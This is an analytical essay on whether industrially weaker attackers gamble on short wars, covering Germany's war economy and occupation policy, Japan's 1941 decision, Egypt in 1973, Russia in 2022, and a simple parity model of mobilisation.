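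In December the Red Army defeated the Germans outside Moscow. Fresh Soviet divisions, German losses and the failure of supplies to reach the front all contributed. Urgent orders for the army competed with the aircraft and submarine programmes for the same workers and materials. The government could not reconcile these demands, and declared a long Christmas holiday in the arms plants to give managers time to sort out their orders. The "Armament 1942" order followed on 10 January 1942, and Milward took it as the end of the blitzkrieg economy.

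*The German war economy in 1941* concludes that even then Hitler took only token steps towards total war, because he still trusted in another quick victory. "Token" is hard to reconcile with an economy that already spent more than half of its national income on the war. The conclusion is more convincing about Hitler's confidence, since he launched another major offensive in the summer of 1942, towards the Caucasus oil.

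### A system or a single decision?

Milward thought that German arms priorities had shifted from one campaign to the next since 1939, and that the last of these shifts came in 1941. According to Salavrakos, Tooze finds instead that tanks, artillery and small arms had top priority for the whole year from June 1940. If Tooze is right, the army rearmed steadily throughout that year, and the shift towards the war with Britain was much smaller than Milward supposed.

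The first winter of the war does not fit the cycle either, because officials began it by rationing metals for a long war. According to the publisher's summary of the latest edition of Frieser's *Blitzkrieg-Legende* (2022), German leaders expected battles lasting years, as in the First World War, and had adapted their economic and military planning to this.

The fall of France changed what Germany's leaders thought possible, and Tooze told Rees that the effect would be hard to exaggerate. France, which the German army had failed to defeat in 1918, had collapsed in six weeks. Generals who had expected a bloodbath in the west had been wrong, which made it harder for them to trust their doubts about Russia. Halder's diary entry of January 1941 is hard to reconcile with Milward's account, in which each conquest refilled the stocks for the next campaign. Halder, the army's chief of staff, did not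 believe that conquering the Soviet Union would do much for the economy.

Milward could reply that Germany's leaders turned a lucky victory over France into a policy. That fairly describes how they equipped the army in the eighteen months after June 1940, but not how they ran the economy as a whole. It is also a much smaller claim than the one he made about the years from 1939. The evidence that Germany's leaders made a confident decision in 1940 is considerably stronger than the evidence that they had a standing short-war system.

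### What the occupied countries paid

Conquest was supposed to make up for Germany's industrial weakness. An attacker with too few factories might capture its enemies' factories and gain industrial depth during the war. Germany had a good chance to try this, since it controlled most of continental Europe by the end of 1941.

In a chapter for Broadberry and Harrison's volume, the economic historian Hein Klemann estimated how much occupied Europe contributed to Germany's war effort. In 1938 the economies that Germany would later occupy were together about twice the size of its own, and those in Western Europe alone came to 86 per cent of it. By the end of 1944 the occupied countries had contributed 93.6 billion marks. Booty and forced labour bring the total to 118.2 billion, or 28.6 per cent of the cost of the war. Tooze's estimate is 25 per cent. The historian Götz Aly put it at 70 per cent,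 but Klemann considers Aly's work nearer to journalism than to scholarship.

Klemann calls Germany's exploitation of its empire a failure because Germany did not exploit it as heavily as it taxed itself. If it had, Western Europe alone would have covered around 40 per cent of the cost of the war. The yield was still large by another standard, since the occupied countries added about 40 marks for every 100 that Germany raised at home. But Germany's enemies had more than four times its GDP by 1942, so this addition could not close the gap.

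An occupier can seize a country's machines, stocks and workers, or take a share of what it goes on producing. Seizure is easy but ruins the economy. Taking a share does less damage and yields more over time, but the occupier must keep the factories running. Klemann finds that Germany did both at once, with no settled plan. Göring had expected war to come about five years later than it did, so army officers, party ideologists and officials in Berlin all improvised their own policies.

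In Western Europe, Germany mostly bought what it wanted. Firms in the Netherlands or France filled German orders, but their own country's treasury or central bank paid them, creating money to cover the cost. The orders caused a boom that lasted from late 1940 to the autumn of 1941, and in 1941 the region reached full employment for the first time since 1929.

Then coal and raw materials ran short. The blockade had cut the occupied countries off from their overseas suppliers, and German leaders would not send them materials that German factories also needed. France suffered most, because its own output of coal and raw materials fell. Its legal economic activity dropped by about half, against about a quarter in the Netherlands. France contributed 955 marks per head, compared with 1,667 for the Dutch and 2,379 for the Norwegians. Klemann calculates that if France had contributed at the Dutch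 rate, it would have paid 30 billion marks more, which would have raised the occupied countries' share of the war's cost to 36 per cent. He finds that sabotage did not cause the shortfall.

Coercion then made the shortfall worse. The German civilian workforce fell from 39 million in 1939 to 29 million in 1944, and the most fanatical Nazis, disappointed by deliveries, wanted to bring foreign workers to Germany by force. From 1942 the occupiers took young men from Western Europe too, rounding them up in cinemas, at football matches and on the street. For each man they took, two went into hiding, so the local economy lost three workers for every unwilling worker Germany gained.

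### Plunder in the east

By Klemann's figures, Eastern Europe contributed only 90 marks per head, while Western Europe contributed thirteen times as much, 1,170 marks. Before the war, output per head had been only about twice as high in the west, so the east's poverty explains just a small part of the difference. The figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out booty and forced labour, much of which came from the east.

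War and German policy account for most of the rest. Armies fought back and forth across the occupied Soviet territories for three years, living off the land and destroying what they could not carry away. Germany had also planned to strip the region of food. At a meeting on 2 May 1941, senior officials recorded that Germany could continue the war only if it fed all its armed forces from Russia in the war's third year. They added that tens of millions of people would undoubtedly starve as a result.

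Historians disagree about when the officials meant people to starve. Christian Gerlach argues that they intended it to happen during the fighting. Lübbers thinks they were planning mainly for the time after victory, and that Göring and Herbert Backe, the agriculture ministry's state secretary, brought the policy forward when the campaign began to falter.

Lübbers's records from 31 July 1941 show how little the conquest was yielding. The army had secured 80,000 tonnes of grain and flour, enough for up to twelve armies for a month. In the older Soviet territories at most a fifth of the farm machinery still worked, because the retreating Red Army had followed Stalin's order to destroy what it left behind. Officials had decided to send no coal or scarce materials from Germany to Russian factories, so most of the factories would stay shut. Thomas, who in February had forecast the capture of three-quarters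 of the Soviet war industry, now told his staff to restart only the plants the armed forces needed. There were too few German administrators to run the whole country, and large areas would have to fend for themselves, which the note-taker explained in brackets as "starve".

In the occupied Soviet Union, Poland and the Baltic states, about 14 per cent of the pre-war population died. By Klemann's count, nearly half of the dead were non-Jewish civilians killed by the hardships of the occupation.

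### The case of rubber

Conquest did relieve some shortages. The best evidence is Schmelzing's finding that Germany had ample rubber from December 1941, which he drew from the reports of the economic units that followed the armies. He argues that historians missed this because the official statistics covered only the Reich and the lands it had annexed. The statistics left out twelve occupied territories, including France, Belgium and Ukraine, and barely counted what army units plundered or made on the spot.

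He estimates from these that the Eastern Front supplied more than 107,000 tons of rubber, equal to over a quarter of Germany's documented domestic supply for the whole war. Speer believed that rubber shortages never limited the army's mobility.

Schmelzing treats rubber as a guide to other scarce materials because the economic units ranked them alongside it on the same priority lists. He concludes that raw materials did not seriously constrain the German war economy until well into 1944, and that Germany's supplies were at their best in the summer of 1942. This conclusion is too broad, because officials were melting down church bells for tin in 1942, which suggests that at least tin was in short supply.

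By his own figures, the Germans had moved 3.1 million tons of iron and steel from the occupied Soviet territory to the Reich by February 1944, 61 per cent of what they had found. Over some 32 months, that is about 1.2 million tons a year, a small addition for an economy that made roughly 30 million tons of steel annually.

The figures for rubber and total payments are compatible because captured goods can fill a particular gap even when the conquered economies are producing far below their potential. A quarter more rubber kept trucks moving but did not amount to industrial depth, since Germany kept most of these supplies only while its army held the territory. By Schmelzing's own account, the shortages followed the military defeats, as the Red Army retook it.

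## Did other industrially weaker attackers gamble on a short war?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 hoping to win a quick campaign within a longer war. Other attackers have also faced opponents with more factories or stronger backers, but not all of them planned a rapid conquest. Their possible strategies differ mainly in how much the attacker must achieve quickly.

| Strategy | What the attacker tries to do | What has to be quick |
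| --- | --- | --- |
| Knockout | Destroy the enemy's ability to fight before it can mobilise | The whole war |
| Seize and hold | Capture territory or resources, then defend them until the enemy tires of trying to retake them | The conquests, but not the defence |
| Limited aim | Take something small and use it to force a negotiation | The opening attack |

Only an attacker seeking a knockout needs speed throughout the war. An attacker that plans to seize and hold territory expects a long war and must be able to supply it. An attacker with a limited aim usually wants an early ceasefire, but it can achieve its aim without defeating the enemy's army.

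### Germany before 1914

Before the First World War, Germany had more industry than Britain, France or Russia, but less than the three together. Alfred von Schlieffen, who headed the General Staff until 1906, wrote in a 1909 article that long wars had become impossible because a modern nation lived by trade and industry, which could not stop for years. He argued that no state could wear its enemy down slowly when keeping millions of soldiers in the field cost billions, and that a quick decision was needed to restart the economy. The war planning associated with him aimed to defeat France quickly, before Russia could deploy its full strength.

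Schlieffen's argument that trading nations cannot bear long wars applied to Britain and France as much as to Germany, so it gave Germany no special reason to hurry. Germany's real disadvantage was that the British navy could cut off its overseas trade while Britain kept its own. Schlieffen also concluded that because a long war would be ruinous, it could not happen. But in 1870 Prussia captured the French emperor and much of his army within weeks, and a new French government still raised more forces and fought on for five months. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who had commanded the Prussian armies in that war, warned parliament in 1890 that the next one might last seven years or even thirty.

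*Trade in War*, a study of commerce between enemies, describes how German officials assumed from 1912 that a British blockade would ignore the rights of neutral ships and cut Germany off almost completely. About three-quarters of German imports came by sea. The officials planned to ban exports of food, weapons, medicine and important raw materials as soon as Germany mobilised, and to bring in some American grain through the Netherlands or Sweden, whichever stayed neutral. Moltke's nephew, who succeeded Schlieffen, dropped a planned march through Dutch territory partly to keep the Dutch route open.

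They did much less for industry. Most industries reported having raw materials for about three weeks, and the chemical industry expected to last no longer. The government thought the stocks would stretch further because factories would lose workers and export orders. When army representatives on the Economic Mobilisation Committee raised the organisation of industry for war, its chairman put the matter off until the committee had dealt with food. The finance administration refused to buy large stocks in a crisis because of the cost.

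The officials therefore knew that a long war would be disastrous, and they prepared for a short one because they thought it was the only kind Germany could survive. Their strategy depended on a quick, decisive victory, and Germany had only a small reserve, smaller than in 1939. When the army failed to defeat France in September 1914, Germany had to improvise a war economy.

Germany then fought for four more years, so Schlieffen had badly underestimated what an industrial state could endure. Officials were surprised to find that neutral trade was still possible. The state also took control of raw materials, and chemists found substitutes for some of them.

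In early 1917 German leaders gambled again on a quick victory. They were short of foreign currency and faced unrest over food, and they convinced themselves that submarines attacking all shipping would win the war within six months. According to *Trade in War*, they were so confident that they allowed firms to sell militarily useful goods directly to enemy countries at enormous prices, expecting the war to end before the goods could help the buyers. The submarine campaign brought the United States into the war in April, which made Germany's industrial inferiority much worse.

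### What Japan knew in 1941

Japanese officers drew a different lesson from the First World War. According to *Japan Prepares for Total War*, the army focused until 1915 on mobilising as fast as possible, because wars in Asia were short and neutral countries would supply whatever the fighting consumed. Then its observers in Europe reported that a great war would last more than a year and that countries unable to supply themselves would lose. An influential group of staff officers decided that Japan needed its own raw materials, and in 1931 members of the group seized Manchuria without orders from Tokyo.

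Kobayashi (2025), in *プロスペクト理論からみた対米開戦* ("The decision for war with the United States, seen from prospect theory"), finds that Manchuria yielded less ore, coal and oil than the army had hoped, and that Japan had little capital to develop it. The army moved further into China in search of resources, and full-scale war began there in 1937. By the end of 1940 Japan had 49 divisions, up from 17, and 27 of them were in China. It had also become more dependent on the countries it was preparing to fight. Factories that had made cloth for export lost their raw materials to the arms industry, so Japan earned less foreign currency to buy oil and machine tools.

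Smethurst (2020) reports in *Planning for War* that in 1936-37 American GDP was almost five times Japan's and American manufacturing output was nine times Japan's. The gap could be much wider for single products. Colonel Iwakuro Hideo, who ran one of the army's economic study groups, is said to have told Japan's leaders in August 1941 that the United States made 20 times as much steel and more than 100 times as much oil, and that its overall advantage was about ten to one.

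The army's best-known economic study came from the Akimaru unit, a research group led by Lieutenant Colonel Akimaru Jiro that brought in leading economists, including the Marxist Arisawa Hiromi. Arisawa later said that the unit had told the army the economic ratio between the Anglo-American side and Japan was 20 to 1, and that the army had burned the report because it disliked the conclusion. His account became the standard story, in which the generals ignored the experts.

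The story is at least partly wrong. Makino (2015), in *『英米合作経済抗戦力調査（其二）』（陸軍秋丸機関報告書）*, describes the second volume of the unit's report on Britain and the United States, which he had found for sale at a second-hand bookshop the year before. It is dated July 1941 and marked top secret. Neither volume assesses Japan's economy, so neither contains the 20-to-1 ratio. Arisawa and Akimaru may have given the ratio aloud, but the only evidence is their recollection. The unit's later publications refer to the report as already distributed, so it is very unlikely that it was burned immediately.

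In the report, the economists looked for weak points. They found plenty when they considered Britain alone, but most disappeared when they counted American supplies. America's surplus of oil, for example, more than covered Britain's shortage. The main weakness left was shipping. Britain needed $5.75 billion of finished munitions from the United States and had to carry them in its own ships. The economists estimated that Britain needed a fleet of at least 11 million tons, and that British and American yards could build at most 2.5 million tons in 1941 and 4 million in 1942. They argued that Britain's ability to fight would fall sharply if Germany and Italy sank more than the yards could build. They recommended cutting Britain off from its colonies as well as attacking its shipping.

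This was a reasonable analysis of Britain but of little use against the United States, which depended less on imports. The shipbuilding forecast was also far too low. In 1942 American yards alone launched about twice the total predicted for that year. Makino thinks an attentive reader could still have seen from the report that war with the two powers was reckless. But the army had asked the economists for weak points, and they supplied them. One of Akimaru's collaborators recalled that the decision for war was made elsewhere, and that the scholars catered to the mood by adding that even so strong an economy might be broken.

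### The cabinet that lost the war in August

In the summer of 1941, students at the Total War Research Institute, which the government had founded in 1940 to train promising officials and officers, formed a mock cabinet and played out the coming war. *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War No. 1* preserves their decisions in a postwar English translation. The players used letters for countries. N is clearly Japan, A the United States, B Britain, D the Soviet Union and X Germany, and E is almost certainly the Dutch East Indies.

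In the game Japan failed to obtain enough goods by negotiation, and in October 1941 the mock cabinet decided to occupy E. The invasion began on 15 November. The United States and Britain broke off economic relations, and the ministers for war, the navy and foreign affairs urged an immediate attack on both. The cabinet hesitated until 10 December, after an American attack on Japanese transports, and opened its offensive ten days later.

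The players had struggled to supply the country even before the invasion. In August they were already short of 300,000 workers, and in September they put private shipping under state control. In December, with the fighting under way, they cut the rice ration. Early in 1942 air raids on Tokyo burned down 32,000 houses. By July the armed forces wanted to double the national plan for raw materials. Many ministers thought this was more than the country could produce, so the cabinet could not agree on whether to fight the Soviet Union as well.

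*Momentum to War* (2026), a post on the personal blog Friar Musings, reports that the institute concluded in late August 1941 that Japan would lose any war with the United States, and that army intelligence had reached similar estimates. The blog is a weak source, but participants gave the same account after the war. They recalled that General Tojo Hideki, then army minister, thanked them but said their work was only a desk exercise, and that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either, yet had won.

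Tojo was right that Japan had beaten a larger country, but the precedent was poor. Russia had supplied its army by a single railway across Siberia while revolution broke out at home. Japan had also borrowed heavily in London and New York to pay for that war, and in 1941 it would be fighting Britain and the United States.

### The oil clock

In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets, and the freeze soon became an embargo on oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from America, and its reserves would last roughly two years in peacetime or about 18 months in a war.

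Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the Navy General Staff, argued that the embargo made waiting the worst choice. He told a conference in October that the navy alone burned 400 tons of oil an hour. The United States had begun an enormous naval programme in 1940, and Japanese planners reckoned that their fleet's strength would fall from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's in 1941 to only about 30 per cent by 1944. Nagano compared Japan to a sick man who would certainly decline if left alone but might recover after a dangerous operation.

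The comparison left out a third option, accepting American terms and buying oil again. Nagano's figures showed only that Japan should fight soon if it was going to fight at all.

At an imperial conference on 5 November, Suzuki Teiichi, the head of the Cabinet Planning Board, presented a forecast of Japan's wartime oil supply. He set aside 1.5 million of the 8.4 million kilolitres in stock as a minimum reserve and assumed that most of the new supply would come from captured wells in the Dutch East Indies.

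| Million kilolitres | First year | Second year | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In stock at the start | 6.90 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| New supply | 0.85 | 2.60 | 5.30 |
| Consumption | 5.20 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Left at the end | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Suzuki's forecast left Japan with about 11 days' consumption above its reserve at the end of the second year, so a small error would have broken the plan. But the forecast covers three years of fighting, so the planners were not expecting a war of a few months.

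### Seize, hold and outlast

Japanese planners said openly that the war was likely to be long. At the imperial conference of 6 September, Nagano explained that even a decisive naval victory would not end the war, because the United States would use its safe position and superior industry to prolong it. Wada likewise notes in *Japanese Perspective of Total War* that the army and navy officers in charge of operations predicted a long total war before it began.

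Only the opening had to be quick. Japan planned to overrun Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies in a few months, before the United States and Britain could reinforce them. It would then hold a ring of islands and coasts from the Kuriles to Burma, ship oil, rubber and tin home from inside it, and inflict such heavy losses on every American advance that Washington would prefer to negotiate.

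On 15 November Japan's government and high command adopted a plan for ending the war. Japan would help force out China and Britain, with Germany and Italy contributing much of the effort against Britain, and American will to fight would then collapse. Makino notes that the plan closely resembles the Akimaru unit's advice.

The plan therefore depended on a German victory that Japan could not bring about. In a late 1941 study, reprinted after the war as *Appendix No 2*, the Foreign Ministry and the high command predicted that the German-Soviet war "should end in victory for Germany", since German troops were already close to Moscow. The Red Army began its counter-offensive there on 5 December, two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

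Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the main fleet, had less faith that Japan could hold on. He had opposed war with the United States, and the prime minister, Prince Konoye, remembered him saying that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in the second and third years. The naval staff had planned to wait for the American fleet near Japan and destroy it there. Yamamoto wanted to strike it at its base in Hawaii on the first day, hoping to break American morale. Yamamoto's staff said he would resign if the navy refused, and Nagano gave way.

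Nagano's staff needed Americans to decide, after years of losses, that distant colonies were not worth fighting for, while Yamamoto was trying to all but break American morale in one battle. The attack on Pearl Harbor protected the southern conquests for some months, but it also made Americans far more willing to fight a long war, and Japan's whole plan for ending the war depended on their being unwilling.

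The conquests went better than planned, and Japan controlled nearly everything it wanted by the spring of 1942. After the fall of Singapore a few army officers suggested offering Britain a compromise peace, but most ignored the idea. Japan instead pushed its perimeter outwards. It lost four carriers at Midway in June, and the fighting around Guadalcanal then destroyed ships and aircraft it could not replace.

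The oilfields yielded more in the first two years than Suzuki had forecast, but the armed forces also burned much more. The plan failed mainly at sea. The planners had expected to lose at most about a million tons of merchant shipping in any year, but in 1944 Japan lost nearly four million, mostly to American submarines and aircraft. Oil wells in Sumatra were of little use without tankers to carry the oil to the fleet and the factories. An attacker that seizes resources and tries to hold them must keep them working and connected to its forces and industry, which takes the industrial capacity it went to war to acquire.

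### Why they chose it anyway

Smethurst believes that Japan's elite staff officers knew they could not win and went to war anyway, for reasons that included resentment of Western arrogance, careerism and faith in the superior courage of Japanese soldiers. He also writes that many of these officers seemingly misunderstood how weak Japan was, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they knew they could not win. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that they knew the economic ratios but disagreed or deceived themselves about whether those ratios would decide the war.

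Kobayashi offers a psychological explanation based on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on how people choose under risk. Most people would rather take a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than a certain loss of $900, although the average loss is the same. People also tend to give too much weight to small chances of escaping a loss.

For the army, the certain loss was withdrawal from China, which the United States demanded. Tojo told the conference of 5 November that Japan had sent a million men there, suffered more than a hundred thousand dead and wounded or bereaved families, and spent tens of billions of yen, and that all this had to produce results. Kobayashi adds that the officers who had led the army since the 1930s saw the American terms as a humiliating return to an order they had set out to overthrow. War therefore seemed preferable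 to withdrawal, even though it would probably end in defeat.

This explains well why the army would not consider the option missing from Nagano's comparison. But Kobayashi goes too far when he calls the choice inevitable, because the army could see the case for cutting its losses. His article records that the General Staff planned in 1938 to reduce its forces in China if it could not settle the war by 1940, and dropped the idea only when commanders in the field objected. Prospect theory also doesn't explain the timing, but Japan's dwindling oil stocks do.

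Hitler attacked Poland in 1939 with a reasonable hope that Britain and France would stay out, whereas Japan deliberately attacked a stronger power, the United States. Japan was still gambling, but on the Americans losing patience rather than on a short war.

### Egypt in 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967. Egypt had more than ten times Israel's population and an economy of roughly similar size, so it was not industrially weaker in the way Japan was. Its weakness was military. The Israeli air force controlled the sky, Israeli tank crews were better trained, and the United States could resupply Israel. Egypt depended on weapons from the Soviet Union, which was reluctant to provide enough for a full reconquest.

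President Anwar Sadat wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock, which did not require recovering Sinai by force. General Saad el-Shazly, the chief of staff, planned to cross the Suez Canal, advance about ten kilometres and dig in. Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian bank could protect the troops up to that distance, so Israel would have to attack without its usual air support.

Egypt had to cross the Suez Canal before Israel, which kept a small standing army, could bring its reservists to the front, which took two or three days. Egypt attacked by surprise on 6 October 1973, while Syria attacked from the north. Egypt got five divisions across within about a day, with far fewer casualties than it had expected. On 8 October Egyptian infantry with guided missiles drove back the first large Israeli counter-attack.

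After that, delay did not obviously favour Israel, which had called up a large part of its workforce and could not keep so many people under arms for long. This reverses the usual position of an industrially weaker attacker, whose enemy becomes more dangerous as it mobilises.

Sadat then abandoned his plan. Syria was losing, and he had led the Syrians to believe that Egypt would push on to the mountain passes deeper in Sinai. On 14 October, against Shazly's advice, he sent his armour beyond the protection of the missiles, and it lost about 250 tanks in a day. Israeli forces crossed the canal westward and had surrounded one of Egypt's two field armies by the time the fighting stopped.

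Egypt nevertheless got most of what it had fought for. American diplomats arranged a first withdrawal of Israeli troops in January 1974, Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, and Israel returned the last large part of Sinai in 1982. Sadat's move from the Soviet to the American side and his visit to Jerusalem also contributed to this outcome. But an attacker can still achieve a limited aim after the battle turns against it if outside powers want a settlement and stop the fighting in time. If Washington had let Israel destroy the surrounded army, historians would probably describe the plan as another failed gamble.

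### Russia in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that a plan for a short war is not necessarily evidence of a weak economy. In 2021 Russian GDP was about nine times Ukraine's. Russia also had large arms factories and stocks of Soviet equipment, and its own oil, gas and steel. Yet it planned one of the shortest campaigns in this comparison. Analysts who studied captured Russian documents reported that Russia planned to break Ukrainian resistance in about ten days and be ready to annex the country by August 2022.

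The Russian leadership chose speed because it expected little resistance. It sent troops towards Kyiv in long columns, with too few soldiers to take a defended city, and counted on the government to flee or fall. By early April 2022 Russia had withdrawn from northern Ukraine. Its plan for a quick victory had failed, as Germany's had in 1914, but Russia could keep fighting. It called up 300,000 reservists that September, raised military spending to about 7 per cent of GDP by 2024, and bought drones from Iran and shells from North Korea.

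Whether Russia counts as industrially weaker depends on whether the countries arming Ukraine are included in the comparison. Together they have more than 20 times Russia's GDP. By the definition that compares an attacker with the coalition it would face in a long war, Russia would be far weaker than Germany was in 1942. But those countries sent weapons and money rather than armies, and they converted little of their industry to arms production, so in early 2024 Russia was outproducing them in artillery shells, the ammunition that mattered most at the front. NATO officials estimated then that Russia was making about three million shells a year, against about 1.2 million in the United States and Europe together.

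At the end of 2025, nearly four years after Russia invaded Ukraine, the two sides were still fighting while American officials pressed for a settlement. Russia held about a fifth of the country. By then its strategy looked like seize and hold, with Moscow hoping that Ukraine's backers would tire first. Japan had likewise hoped that American voters would tire of war, but it had far less industry than Russia to sustain a long one.

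## When does time work against the attacker, and how often do quick wars succeed?

Time works against an attacker when its enemies' forces will grow faster than its own. In 1941, for example, Japan's naval planners expected their fleet to fall further behind the American one every year. Political scientists have studied how much such expectations contribute to wars, and whether attackers who count on a quick victory usually get one.

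### Why attackers want a quick decision

John Mearsheimer argued in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) that leaders who would like to attack sometimes hold back because of the kind of war they expect. If they foresee attrition, a series of set-piece battles that wear both armies down, they usually stay at peace, because their losses would be too great even if they won. They are most likely to attack when they think they can drive armoured forces through a weak point and make the enemy's army collapse before most of it has fought. An attack for a limited aim falls between the two, since it may begin with few losses but turn into attrition if the defender refuses to settle.

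Germany's hesitation in the winter of 1939-40 fits this argument well. The generals resisted an attack in the west while their plan was a frontal advance through Belgium, and became more willing after Manstein proposed a better one. But the argument doesn't explain where leaders' expectations come from, and a government that badly wants a war can persuade itself that it will be short. It also doesn't easily explain why Japan attacked in 1941 even though its planners expected years of fighting.

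T. V. Paul dealt with that kind of case in *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994), a study of six wars that weaker states started against stronger ones: Japan in 1904 and 1941, China in Korea in 1950, Pakistan in 1965, Egypt in 1973 and Argentina in 1982. He found four conditions that made such attacks more likely:

- The attacker has a strategy for a limited aim and does not need to destroy the stronger side's forces.
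- It holds a temporary advantage in offensive weapons.
- It expects a great power to support or protect it.
- Insecure or militaristic leaders have gained control of its government.

None of these requires the attacker to have the stronger economy. But Paul chose only cases in which the weaker state attacked, so his study cannot show how often states in the same conditions stayed at peace.

### Closing windows

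Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) distinguishes a window of opportunity (a fading chance to attack successfully) from a window of vulnerability (a growing danger of being attacked). Either gives a government a reason to fight now instead of later. In 1914 some German generals wanted war before Russia completed an army expansion due to finish in 1917. Van Evera also argued that war is more likely when an attacker can capture useful resources and use them to take more.

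Dale Copeland went further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that the states most likely to start major wars are strong military powers that expect a deep and unavoidable decline. He applied this to Germany in both world wars, with Russia as the rising rival. The 2020 study *Desperate Measures*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, objects that Copeland treats Britain as a secondary concern for Hitler. It argues instead that Hitler most feared a long war with the British Empire, eventually backed by the United States. Both accounts hold that Hitler thought time was against him, but they disagree about which enemy would benefit from it.

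An attacker's shrinking chance of victory does not by itself explain a war, because war destroys wealth that both sides could share by making a deal. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) explains why they may fail to make one. Suppose two countries dispute a province that will yield 100 a year for ten years, and war would destroy a tenth of the total. The attacker has a 70 per cent chance of winning today but only 20 per cent if it waits a year while the defender arms.

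Fighting today is worth 70 per cent of 900 to the attacker, or 630. Both sides would be better off if the defender paid the attacker 65 a year for ten years. The attacker would get 650, and the defender would keep 350 instead of the 270 it could expect from a war. But after a year the defender would be strong and would have no reason to keep paying. The attacker could then threaten only a war that it would probably lose, worth 162 to it. Even if the defender handed over all of the first year's income, the attacker could count on no more than 262 by waiting, so it fights.

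The problem would disappear if the defender could bind itself, for instance by limiting its rearmament under inspection or handing over a fortress that protects the province. Such steps are hard to take because they would leave the defender weak against an attacker that has just threatened war. *A Theory of Power Wars*, by Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, reaches a related result with a model in which war comes mainly from a mismatch between a country's military and political power. In that model, looking ahead usually makes both sides more aggressive. An attacker with a temporary military lead has this kind of mismatch.

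The same distrust can prevent a war from ending when the attacker planned. Reiter (2010) argues in *How Wars End* that a country may refuse a limited settlement and pursue absolute victory if it fears that its enemy would break the peace. Such fear was one obstacle to the compromise peace Japan hoped for, since Americans had little reason to trust a country that had attacked their fleet without warning.

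### A simple race

It is easier to see how an attacker can lose its advantage over time in a model that leaves out combat losses. The attacker has 100 units of military force and makes 5 more each month. The defender has 40 units, and its output rises steadily from 2 units a month to 20 over 24 months, then stays there.

After *t* months the attacker has 100 + 5*t* units. During the first two years the defender's monthly output grows by 0.75 each month, so the defender has 40 + 2*t* + 0.375*t*² units. The parity date is the month when the defender's accumulated forces equal the attacker's.

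| Month | Attacker | Defender | Defender, if it starts six months late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 130 | 66 | 52 |
| 12 | 160 | 118 | 78 |
| 18 | 190 | 198 | 130 |
| 24 | 220 | 304 | 210 |

The two sides reach parity after about 17 months. The defender starts to outproduce the attacker after four months, but it needs another year to make up for the attacker's head start. An attacker that can choose its date loses little by waiting a month or two, but its advantage falls from 2.5:1 to about 2:1 after six months and to 1.4:1 after a year.

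If the defender starts its build-up six months late and keeps making 2 units a month in the meantime, it reaches parity at about 25 months, nearly eight months later than it would have without the delay. An attacker that can keep its enemy complacent therefore gains more time than the length of the delay itself.

Conquest can also delay parity. If captured factories doubled the attacker's output from the first month, parity would come at about 28 months, or at about 25 if the doubling took six months. Occupied Europe added only about 40 per cent to what Germany raised at home, and an increase of that size would move parity from 17 months to 21.

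The result changes if the attacker's output doubles every six months. It reaches 10 units a month after half a year and 80 after two years, when the defender is making 20. The attacker's lead grows every month, so the defender never catches up. The ratio between them falls at first, to a little under 2 to 1 after about a year, but by the end of the second year it is back near its starting level and rising. An attacker that can sustain this growth and wait more than two years has no reason to hurry. The United States nearly matched this growth for two years. By Harrison's estimates, its military spending rose from 2 per cent of national income in 1940 to 31 per cent in 1942, so the share doubled about every six months. But the share had started from almost nothing and could not keep doubling, since no country can spend more than its whole income on war, and in 1943 it rose only to 42 per cent.

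Even a very successful opening attack changes the parity date only a little. If the attacker destroyed 30 of the defender's 40 units on the first day and lost none of its own, parity would still come after 20 months, because nearly all of the defender's later strength has yet to be built. To win quickly, the attacker therefore has to capture or destroy the defender's factories or break its government's will to fight. Destroying the existing army is enough only if it opens the way to the rest of the country.

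The parity date shows when the balance of forces turns, which is usually some time before either side is beaten. An attacker can go on fighting for years after its enemies overtake it, as Germany did. Parity also does not determine who wins. Germany defeated France in 1940 with fewer tanks than the Allies had, and a defender behind good natural barriers can hold out against a much stronger attacker. The model counts every unit as if it were already at the front, although American tanks in Detroit had to be shipped to Tunisia before they could fight there.

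### How fast did Britain and America mobilise?

The defender in the model multiplies its output by ten in two years. Harrison's estimates of the military burden in *The economics of World War II* suggest this is not unrealistically fast. The table gives military spending as a share of national income.

| Year | Britain (%) | United States (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | 15 | 1 |
| 1940 | 44 | 2 |
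| 1941 | 53 | 11 |
| 1942 | 52 | 31 |
| 1943 | 55 | 42 |

Britain, which had started to rearm in the 1930s, made most of the shift within about a year. The United States began later and took about three years. In his chapter on America for Broadberry and Harrison, Price Fishback cites a much lower defence share for 1941, 5.1 per cent, probably because American budget years then ended in June. Spending was rising so fast that moving the period by six months can halve the figure.

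The American economy had unusual room to expand. Unemployment was 9.5 per cent in 1940 and below 2 per cent from 1943, and real GDP rose by 72 per cent between 1940 and 1945, so the military took a growing share of a growing economy. The government also stopped the production of cars, civilian housing and most consumer durables. Fishback stresses that the war effort meant longer hours, rationing and higher taxes for Americans, and that consumption per person, properly measured, stayed below its 1940 level throughout the war.

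Britain mobilised quickly partly because of other countries. David Edgerton argues in the same volume that Britain could mobilise so heavily because it was rich and could import a great deal while exporting very little. A rich country has more left for weapons after feeding and housing its people, and importing food freed British workers from farming. In the emergency of mid-1940 the government deliberately ran down its foreign currency reserves, expecting American help later. From March 1941 the United States supplied goods without immediate payment under the Lend-Lease Act, and by 1944 these supplies were adding more than 15 per cent to British output. Australia, Argentina and others in effect lent Britain money by accepting payment in sterling that they could not spend until after the war.

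An attacker that counted only Britain's own factories in 1940 would therefore have set the parity date much too late. Dating the defender's build-up from the attack would also have been a mistake. When Japan attacked in December 1941, the United States had already been expanding its navy and arms plants for about 18 months.

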